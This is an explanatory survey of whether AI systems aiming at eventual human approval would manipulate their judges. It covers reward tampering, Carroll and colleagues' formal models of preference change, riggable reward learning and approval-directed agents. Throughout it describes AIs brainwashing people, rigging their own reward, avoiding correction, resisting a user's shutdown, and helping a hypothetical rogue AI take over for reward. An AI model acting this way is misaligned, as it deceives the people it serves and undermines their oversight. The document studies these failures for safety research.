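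Byrnes's optimist expects an AI that cared about norms to notice such a drift and object. In Byrnes's version, the AI also wants the universe to end up as "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The pessimist replies that drift doesn't need a plan, since human culture has changed enormously by following local incentives with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead.

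The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. The AI's virtues were supposed to be safe because they concern how it acts and not what results, but now they include a concern for where culture is heading. The optimist answers that a person can care about both, as parts of a single picture of how they affect the world. The pessimist isn't satisfied, because the two concerns will sometimes conflict and nothing guarantees that the AI will then put the future first.

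The optimist also argues that if a strong enough desire for people's pleasure overrides everything else in the AI, and a weak enough one does nothing, then some strength in between should do something useful without overriding the rest. The pessimist calls this "not an airtight argument", and that seems right. A balance that holds in any one decision could still fail over a century of small ones, and Byrnes doesn't know what the right strength would be.

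A far-sighted AI would probably notice the drift it was causing. The optimist has a good case that it would object if it values honesty for its own sake, but an AI that values only the approval of whoever is alive at the end has no reason to object, because those people approve. So deliberate drift follows from the goal as stated, and it amounts to slow brainwashing. Accidental drift requires a different AI from the ruthless optimiser, one that cares about norms but also wants something that conflicts with them.

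### What counts as approval

An AI learns about approval through evidence such as a rating, a smile or a number in a database. If its goal refers to this evidence, it can satisfy the goal by controlling the evidence, whatever people think. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering. They study when a reinforcement learning system has a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward, and describe design principles that remove the reason for two types of tampering. An AI that controlled its own approval record would not need to brainwash anyone. It would only need to stop people from correcting the record, but that could be reason enough to disempower them.

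The natural fix is to specify that the goal is approval itself rather than the record of it, but examples may not be enough to teach an AI the difference, as Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Suppose people train an AI to recognise bridge-building from labelled situations. The AI might learn the intended concept, or it might learn "situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system". The second concept always fits the training data at least as well, because it describes exactly where the labels came from. If a tired labeller marks a picture of a pier as bridge-building, only the second concept matches that label.

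More examples can't fix this. Developers would need a case that people labelled good but that should count as bad, and they would have to label it bad to use it as a bad example. Similarly, developers may want people to approve for good reasons, but they can only supply cases that somebody marked as good.

Demski tentatively suggests fixing this by having people classify made-up cases, including some from imaginary worlds where bridges are still bridges but nobody is labelling anything. Raters could likewise reject an invented case in which people approve because someone has fooled them. For this to work, the AI has to explain the concepts it is considering in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own. His argument shows only that the labelled examples don't rule out the wrong concept, and leaves open which concept an AI would learn.

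### The dispute over smiling faces

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about a simpler version of this problem for years. In 2001, Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Those more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

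Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that an AI could satisfy such a goal with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that any real intelligence would form a model of what makes people happy in the long term, such as family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

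Yudkowsky included the objection in a 2006 draft book chapter, where he asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this was contradictory, because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that an AI could easily tell a human smile from a molecular smiley and still put them in the same category. If its training examples included three smiles, some dogs and a boat, they wouldn't determine which category a molecular smiley belongs in. In an earlier email, he wrote that nobody would correct the AI while it was weak, because it couldn't yet make molecular smileys, and that by the time it could, it would be too late to correct it. He illustrated the error with a story, which he says may not be true, about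 a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. OpenAI uses a better-documented example, a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising signs of disease.

Hibbard's best reply was that almost everyone would agree that a molecular smiley isn't a human being, and an AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to say so too. He pointed out that he had already moved to a design like this in 2004. One part of the AI would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. Another part would learn to make those humans happy. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could manufacture the agreement as well, with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He dismissed Hibbard's further safeguards,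 including the rule about the dead, as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

Hibbard was right that a capable AI can learn how people classify things, and present-day language models can easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a happy person. Yudkowsky was also right that an AI can know what people mean without aiming at it. His strongest argument, in *Magical Categories* (2008), applies even if the AI classifies smiles correctly. He supposes that Hibbard succeeds in teaching an AI exactly which human expressions count as smiles. A superintelligence could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

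Hibbard later conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. This matters more here than the argument about smileys, because an AI would fill the galaxy with smileys only if it had learned the wrong category, but it could alter people to meet the goal even if it had learned the right one. Likewise, an AI could understand human approval perfectly and still produce it by changing the humans.

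### Who else could pay

An AI that cares about reward from anyone, at any later date, might also work for someone other than its developers. Mallen raises this as a speculative possibility in a note to Redwood Research's January post on fitness-seekers, his term for AIs that aim to do well in training or to be selected for use. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), he calls it plausible but "quite uncertain".

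If a rogue AI takes over the world in ten years, it could look up what today's AIs did and reward the actions that helped it. It would already have received the help by then, but Mallen expects whoever ends up in power to put at least some resources into such rewards, because they would need very few. An AI today could predict this and start helping without ever receiving a message from the rogue AI.

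The same January note describes a variant, which Mallen credits to Carlsmith, involving an AI that cares only about reward in the near future. This AI might suspect that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and that rewards it for working towards a takeover. If it believed this, its short horizon would not keep it from pursuing a takeover, because the simulator would control even its immediate reward.

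How much such offers could sway an AI depends again on whether reward has a ceiling. Say the AI thinks its developers have a 90% chance of staying in control and a rival has a 10% chance of replacing them, and that each side rewards only its own supporters. If both can pay at most 1, loyalty to the developers is worth 0.9 and helping the rival 0.1. If the rival can pay 10, helping it is worth 1, and the AI should switch sides. (These numbers are invented too.)

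None of this follows from a goal of eventual human approval alone. Except in the simulation case, the AI has to care about reward beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026), which Mallen co-wrote, gives one reason it might. The texts models first learn from often refer to an AI in the singular, by its model name, so a model may start out wanting reward for every copy of itself, and later training may not remove that desire. The AI must also expect someone else to control the rewards. If its goal names particular people, a rival can't simply credit it with reward and would have to get those people to approve or convince the AI that simulated versions of them count.

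Mallen's suggested defences include making the developers' continued control look likely and worthwhile to the AI, and training it to respond only to rewards they give. He is wary of doing the first by giving the AI false beliefs about who will win, partly because these could worsen its strategic advice. The training could stop distant outsiders from influencing the AI with rewards, but the AI would still have a reason to influence the developers themselves.

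## Formal models of an AI that can change its judges

Most methods for aligning an AI treat a person's preferences as a fixed scoring rule that the AI should learn and then satisfy. That assumption makes it impossible to study eventual approval, because the worry is that the AI will change the scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which preferences can change. Their examples are tiny, mostly with one or two situations and two states of mind, so a reader can check by hand when an AI does best by changing its judge.

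### Adding a mind to the model

These models build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world, picks an action, and receives a score from a reward function. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total score over H steps.

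A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the judge's mental state θ, which can change along with the world. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states s that the world can be in.
- Θ, the set of mental states θ that the judge can be in.
- A, the set of actions a that the AI can take.
- P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the judge to mind θ′ after the AI takes action a.
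- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a judge in mind θ gives to a step. There is one such function for each θ.

The fourth part gives the AI power over people, because its action affects which mind comes next. The fifth part lets every mind score every step, including steps that happen while the judge has a different mind. For example, you may have firm views today about how a nurse should treat you if you become delirious, and disagree with those views once you are delirious.

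A modeler can count θ as part of the world's state and go back to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any fixed way of scoring a whole history, as long as the state records everything so far. Someone still has to choose the way of scoring, and the simplest choice is to score each moment as the judge sees it at that moment.

To say that an AI influenced someone, you also need to know what would have happened otherwise. The model compares the AI's policy with a do-nothing policy, π_noop. People change without an AI's help, so even under π_noop the judge's mind follows some course, with a probability for each possible sequence of minds. A policy π influences the judge if

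P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every optimal policy for it changes how the judge develops. This definition includes side effects. An AI rewarded only for acting randomly gains nothing from changing anyone's mind, but its objective still creates an influence incentive if its random behaviour always changes people.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

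In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
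| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he has become a believer. Influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it, even to a Bob who doesn't believe. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Before the AI can do what Bob wants, its designers have to decide which Bob's scores count.

An objective called real-time reward scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The AI's first influencing action scores −100, since natural Bob is still the judge. After that, influenced Bob gives the AI 100 points a step. Over H steps, influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1) points and inaction earns 10H, so influence scores higher when H is at least 3.

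Now suppose Bob scores everything by the views he holds at the end, including what he objected to at the time. Influence then earns 100H, and it scores highest even if there is only one step.

| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence, scored by Bob at each step | Influence, scored by Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

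Scoring by the final mind gives the "final reward" objective, which is the formal version of eventual approval. In the notation for the four kinds of approval,

A(p, θ_T(p)) = the sum over all steps of R_θ(s, a, s′), with θ = θ_T(p)

where p is the AI's policy and θ_T(p) is the mind it has produced by the end. Under real-time reward, later gains have to outweigh Bob's original objection. Under final reward, the objection never enters the sum.

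The AI doesn't have to keep the judge in a changed state for long, either. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original mind gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, and their changed mind gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both minds prefer inaction. Under real-time reward, the best policy is to influence the person at every step but the last, because the changed mind gives higher scores for everything. (These higher scores correspond to M in the earlier invented example, where changed people could give more approval than anyone can now.) Under final reward, the best policy is to leave the person alone until the last step and then change their mind just before the verdict. The changed mind then gives 25 points for each earlier step and 20 for the last.

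The arithmetic shows that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist only if the two Bobs' scores share a common scale, so that 100 points from one can cancel 100 from the other. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense even within one life. Letting natural Bob give −1,000 to show how much he minds wouldn't solve the problem, because influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two would stop.

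The numbers don't show which Bob is right, either. Carroll and colleagues give another example with identical mathematics, in which Diana is lying tired on the couch and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Plenty of people would side with natural Bob and energised Diana, but no objective based only on the mathematics can match both judgments.

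### Eight possible objectives

The paper compares eight ways to decide whose scores count. In the table, r_t(θ) is the score that mind θ gives to step t, and Σ_t means a sum over all steps. The AI maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Changing people early pays if they then give higher scores |
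| Final reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Only the person the AI has produced gets a say |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_0) | If later minds don't count, the AI has no reason to change them | Can lock people in, move them away from θ_0, or make them miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · r_t(θ) | People's values should count as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people grow in new ways, and can still favour influence |
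| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t), choosing only from policies that don't influence the judge | Rules out influence directly | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | An AI that can't see the future can't plan to exploit it | Some influence pays within one step, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_t(θ*) | One particular mind, θ*, has the right values | Somebody has to pick θ*, and pleasing θ* can mean moving the person away from it |
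| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every θ rates at least as high as π_noop, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without a loss to another | No version of the person should lose by the AI's existence | Often permits only inaction |

Myopic reward resembles immediate approval. Privileged reward resembles idealised approval, and Carroll and colleagues' example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Initial reward comes closest to present-judge approval, but differs because in this model a mind scores what happens in the world and can't directly score a change from one mind to another. Natural Bob can give the AI a lower score for showing him conspiracy theories. But if it made him believe them in a way he had no other objection to, his score wouldn't reflect the change.

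Carroll and colleagues also try to place existing systems on the list. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbots trained on human feedback are harder to place, because the match depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, the training looks like myopic reward, since it scores only the next reply. If a step is a single token (a word or part of one), the training looks like final reward, since the rater judges after the whole reply has had its effect. These matches are rough and rely on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can tell a rater's state of mind.

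### The reluctant poet

Initial reward counts only the judge's preferences at the start, so the AI gains nothing from making the judge more generous later. It can still end up changing the judge, as the paper shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it. The original Derek scores a life of poetry highly, so an AI that maximises his original scores gets him writing and keeps him at it, although the later Derek would score each step −10. The AI gains nothing from changing Derek's mind. The change is a side effect of the life he wanted, and his original scores give the AI no reason to avoid it. However unhappy the later Derek is, an AI with this objective should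 act the same way.

Privileged reward has the same weakness, because the argument works for any single favoured mind.

Lock-in occurs if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. His initial scores favour more conspiracy theories, so the AI keeps supplying them. If he then drifts back to his natural state of mind by chance, the AI tries to make him a believer again, against his wishes at the time. Periodically asking him for new scores may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will probably ask to stay one. The paper also gives a more everyday example, a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the outset. If the patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if the patient would soon have questioned them.

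### How far ahead the AI looks

Carroll and colleagues' main theorem concerns real-time reward and applies to a simple class of cases. There are finitely many states, and nothing happens by chance. The judge starts in mind θ_0 and has only one other possible mind, θ_Δ. A particular action, in a state that the AI can reach, moves the judge to θ_Δ, and there is no way back. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average score per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s and mind θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

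r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_0) > ε

where s_0 is the starting state, s′ is the state right after the change, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the judge. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every long enough horizon.

If changed people would give even slightly higher average scores than the AI could ever earn by leaving them alone, a sufficiently far-sighted AI does best by changing them. In the proof, the AI loses a fixed amount of score while getting into a position to influence people. Afterwards, it gains on average more than ε per step over an AI that leaves them alone, so over enough steps the gain exceeds the initial loss.

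Bob's case falls just outside this class, because he can change back, but the calculation works the same way. By influencing him, the AI loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. If influenced Bob gave only 11 points a step for conspiracy theories, the gain would shrink to 1 point a step, and influencing him would still give the AI a higher total once the horizon reached 112 steps.

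Final reward doesn't require this build-up, because the person scores the first step too, after their mind has been changed. So in these examples, the danger of eventual approval doesn't depend on a long horizon. A longer horizon would still matter for a real AI trying to win that approval, because changing people takes time.

More generally, a longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible, since an AI trained in ten-step episodes can't practise a form of persuasion that takes twenty steps. It can also give influence enough time to make up for an initial loss, as with Bob from the third step onward.

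It can also expose influence that backfires, such as clickbait that erodes a reader's trust. In the paper's formal version, a trusting reader scores clickbait above ordinary news, so even a far-sighted AI shows clickbait at the last step, when it has no future trust to protect.

These effects can combine to make influence the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is better only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Several kinds of influence may also be available, so a company that lengthens a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait might find that the system has learned to addict its users.

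The length of a system's horizon isn't always clear, either. In 2016, YouTube chose recommendations one at a time, but judged each by how long the user's whole session was likely to last, which depends partly on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a system on a measure like this should lead to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance, if its predictions become accurate enough. A company that trains an AI on verdicts given months later might likewise end up with a far-sighted system without intending to.

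### Influence that every version of a person accepts

Here is what each objective recommends for Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader, if they start out natural, ambitious and trusting:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence | Encourage poetry, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
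| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Final reward handles the clickbait reader well, which supports the original case for waiting. In Derek's case, though, the AI oddly keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably because stopping brings back the ambitious Derek in time to judge the result.

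Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives under which the AI never influences Bob, pushes Derek into poetry or serves clickbait, whatever the choice of θ*. Under both, the AI does nothing in all three cases. For the reader, doing nothing means serving news, which the paper treats as the default.

ParetoUD was meant to allow more than that. It rests on a condition called unambiguous desirability, which a policy π meets if

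EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the policy's expected total score by the standards of mind θ. In other words, every version of the person must think the AI at least as good as no AI. Doing nothing always passes, and ParetoUD looks for something better among the policies that pass. Suppose that Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take up either career.

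Few cases are this favorable. Natural Bob objects to any influence, so inaction is the only policy that passes. The condition rules out a policy if any mind the person could come to have would object to it. A weak AI may be able to change a person in only a few ways, but a powerful one could turn people into almost anything, including fanatics whom only brainwashing could produce, and their objections would count too. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the AI becomes more capable, and for a very capable AI it may forbid nearly everything. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

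### Rigging the question

The AI in a DR-MDP starts out knowing how each possible mind would score its actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI that has to learn its reward function while acting, for example by asking people. The AI then has a reason to ask in whatever way gets the answer that is easiest to satisfy.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1. Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will ask its mother, even if it loses 1 point by asking her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Losing that point makes asking her worse under both reward functions, but the child accepts the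 loss in order to choose which function applies.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes which reward function it should expect to learn. They prove that every riggable process either leads the agent to choose a guaranteed loss of this kind or would do so after one relabelling of its reward functions.

A riggable process can also give an AI a reason not to ask. In one of the paper's simulations, both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks, it gives banker and doctor equal weight. It learns to go straight for the banker's money without ever asking. It counts this as 4.9 points, though by the doctor's standard it is worth −0.1.

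Making a process unriggable doesn't remove every problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the swap doesn't count as rigging under the formal definition. But the AI will make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

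A learning process has the stronger property of being uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions can't alter. If the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals what was already true. Armstrong and colleagues explain how to use a counterfactual to give any learning process this property. In their example, an AI told to maximise whatever reward people write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It can't change a message written an hour ago, or the message that people would have written if nobody had switched it on. Eventual approval is like the message that people have yet to write, with a wait of years instead of an hour.

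The version in which nobody switches the AI on is close to natural-shifts reward, which also relies on people as they would have been without the AI. It would probably have the same problem with Derek, who without the AI would have gone on wishing he were a poet. The designers also have to settle much of the learning process rigorously in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable".

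### Newer formal work

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on preferences that change for reasons unconnected with the AI. It studies a human and an assistant who earn the same reward, but only the human knows what the human currently wants, so the assistant has to learn from what the human does. The paper's algorithms earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a standard conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

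The 63% guarantee allows the human's preferences to differ in every round but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the first round, so it doesn't cover an AI that can change its judge. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits once the preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits concern the worst case, in which an adversary picks the preferences, so they don't show that an AI must fail with ordinary people it influences.

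The judge can also be software, such as a reward model that developers retrain on data the latest chatbot has helped to shape. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models this as a game in which the chatbot moves first and the reward model adapts to it. Training that ignores the chatbot's effect on its own reward model settles into a misaligned equilibrium. This fits Carroll and colleagues' point that short-sightedness is not reliable protection. The 2026 paper suggests that auditors could check for the chatbot's remaining incentive to steer the reward model at that equilibrium and treat it as a warning sign.

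*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds to the case against relying on past preferences. In its population model, tying AI assistants more strongly to people's historical preferences left the population worse off across a range of conditions. Quickly updating the AI's picture of people's values may offset part of the damage. But fast updates look risky if the AI can shape those values, because it would sooner start treating the results of its own influence as instructions.

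The same paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. No single self would then have complete control. An AI could still gain by producing future selves who give high scores, unless those selves had little weight. Carroll and colleagues also warn that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make plans that contradict one another.

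### What the models leave out

Carroll and colleagues assume in all their results that the possible mental states are known, along with how the AI's actions change them. In practice, someone would have to learn both from data. They sketch a method that groups people in the same mental state, learns one reward function for each group, and estimates from past interactions how people move between states. The method assumes that two people in the same state score things alike and change in the same way.

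Current methods for learning rewards from data also don't separate a lasting preference from a mood or a mistaken belief, so they count a click on clickbait as a sign that the person likes it. A DR-MDP can represent deceiving Bob about the facts and changing what he cares about as the same move from one θ to another.

The do-nothing policy is another simplification. A recommender has to show its users something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of news as the default is somewhat arbitrary. Doing nothing would be even harder to define for an AI that people have relied on for years, because switching it off would change them too.

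The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would or whether training would find the optimal policy. Answering those questions takes experiments, beginning with simulated recommender systems.

More data would not settle which changes of mind are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response to shifts in people's moral judgements depends on why they shift. An AI should give later answers more weight if people are gradually working out what they think, but use methods that resist noise if the answers vary at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, likewise finds that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

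A DR-MDP records which action led to which state of mind, but not whether the person was persuaded fairly. A designer could list honest argument and quiet manipulation as separate actions. But if both lead to the same state of mind, all eight formulas treat them the same unless the scores or later events differ.

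## Letting people as they are now judge the plan

People who would end up pleased at having been manipulated will often object if they hear the plan first. One repair to the goal of eventual approval therefore has the AI work out, before acting, what the judge as they are now would think of each plan, including what it would do to them. In the earlier notation, the score of plan p changes from A(p, θ_T(p)) to A(p, θ_0), so the AI can no longer raise it by changing the judge. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* develops this idea first for an AI that can tamper with its own scoring program, then for one that can tamper with people.

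### An AI that can edit its own scorer

The first step deals with what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever produces it. An AI that predicts its future score and acts to raise it has a reason to rewrite the scoring program. Its designers could punish tampering, but they would have to anticipate every trick while the AI kept learning new ones.

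The alternative is to let the AI's present scoring program rate its plans. Suppose the program counts diamonds. A plan to rewrite the program so that it always reports a million diamonds would produce no more diamonds, so the present program gives that plan a low score. Demski calls AIs built this way observation-utility agents. Byrnes traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who credited it to Nick Hay.

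Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same trick as "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. Let R(s_t; w_t) be the score for the state of the world s_t when the scoring program has settings w_t. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises

Σ_{t>k} R(s_t; w_t)

and the repaired agent maximises

Σ_{t>k} R(s_t; w_k)

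The ordinary agent can raise its total score by changing the later settings. The repaired agent scores everything by the settings it has when it chooses, which its choice can't change.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings determine whether each diamond and each rock is worth +1 or −1 point. The user wants diamonds, but the settings start out the wrong way round. Walking past the user corrects them, and the agent can also flip them itself by stepping on certain tiles.

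| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Repaired agent that plans for later corrections | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Repaired agent that ignores later corrections when planning | Walks past the user, who corrects the settings, and collects diamonds |

The second agent has no incentive to inflate its score, but it avoids correction because its goal is to collect rocks and it predicts that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds. The third agent plans as if its goal will never change, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. As a result, it sometimes undoes its own work, for example by clearing away rocks it has just pushed into place. It also doesn't protect its settings from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether it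 matters more to protect the settings or to let the user change them.

### Putting a person in the scorer's place

An observation-utility agent doesn't tamper with its own program, but if that program is to do whatever people rate highly, the agent can manipulate people into giving high ratings. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and the goal of eventual approval clearly has this problem. The first step was to have the agent judge plans by its current program, and the second is to have the person as they are now rate them. A plan to brainwash that person would then need approval from someone who hasn't been brainwashed yet.

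One example is the safety plan that recommends giving the AI more computers so that it can win readers over later. Under present-judge approval, this recommendation raises the plan's approval only if today's readers would approve of it knowing its purpose, and they presumably wouldn't.

Letting people as they are now judge the plan only works if the rating uses everything the AI expects the plan to do. If the AI rates the plan by how readers would react to a written summary, it is seeking immediate approval again, which rewards sycophancy. Everitt and colleagues discuss a mechanical version of this problem, in which an agent scored on the diamonds in its camera image in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to the lens. One remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, is for the scoring program to read the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of the camera image. The agent then gains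 nothing from the pictures, because it knows they are fake. But the program has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the beliefs of a very capable AI could be hard for anyone to read.

The choice between the second and third agents in the table also arises when the judge is a person. If an AI serves the judge's present views over many years, and foresees that the judge will change their mind and redirect it, it has a reason to prevent that change. The present judge can at least object to this, whereas the "initial reward" in Carroll and colleagues' models could not. But the present judge can also be wrong about what their later self will want, as with the reluctant poet. It seems better to have each action rated by the judge as they are when the AI chooses it.

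### Approval-directed agents

Christiano describes an AI of this kind in *Approval directed agents*. A man called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

This is different from trying to collect as much approval as possible. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Arthur can spend each day either reporting frankly to Hugh or making Hugh more gullible. Hugh would give a frank report 8 points. He would give a day of being worked on 2 points if he understood what was going on, but afterwards he would give everything 10. Over ten days, frank reports earn 80 points. Working on Hugh on the first day and then coasting earns 2 + 9 × 10 = 92, so an AI that maximises total approval works on him. An approval-directed Arthur compares 8 with 2 on the first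 morning and reports frankly. He makes the same comparison every morning, and the later tens never enter into it. (MONA, a training method that comes up later with the experiments, applies a similar idea to rewards.)

Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, since Arthur only predicts what he would say. The imagined Hugh can therefore have hours to think, along with assistants and powerful computers, even when Arthur makes the decision in a fraction of a second.

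But the outcome depends on how the imagined Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Hugh should either give Arthur a lower rating for crossing without knowing that the bridge is safe or make his ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be. For example, if Hugh gave a detour 0.995 even when the bridge was sound, Arthur would take the detour.

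Christiano argues that such agents seem to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but he won't scheme to keep Hugh apathetic. Even an AI with a crude picture of people could predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. In *Act based agents*, Christiano compares the right interpretation of what people want to a target in the middle of a huge crater. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user and avoid manipulating them, which should bring it to the centre over time. A capable AI with a slightly wrong version of the eventual approval goal would instead have reason to defend the error.

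"Act-based" is Christiano's broader term for AIs that serve what a person wants done next instead of pursuing the person's distant goals. He later called their target "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what you would want to happen next if you had a long time to think. In chess, your long-term preference is to win, your short-term preference is the move that looks best at a glance, and your short-term preference on reflection is the move you would choose after hours of analysis. These preferences are short-term because they are about what happens next, but they can still take distant consequences into account. The category is also quite broad, since Christiano includes gaining resources for the user and keeping the user in control.

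Adding "on reflection" creates a problem because a user may want to switch the AI off while the AI predicts that, on reflection, they would want it to keep running. An AI that follows its prediction will resist the user. The more reflection the AI assumes, the closer its target moves to idealised approval.

In one of Christiano's variants, approval can easily come to depend on a later judge again. Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh can enter a rating for any action afterward. A smart enough Arthur will realise that "approval" now means whatever Hugh eventually types. Christiano says that Arthur still wouldn't try to manipulate those entries, because he only predicts the rating of each action and takes the one with the highest rating. But he adds that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects to do himself, since his actions affect what Hugh later types. Christiano wouldn't use this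 version when the stakes are high.

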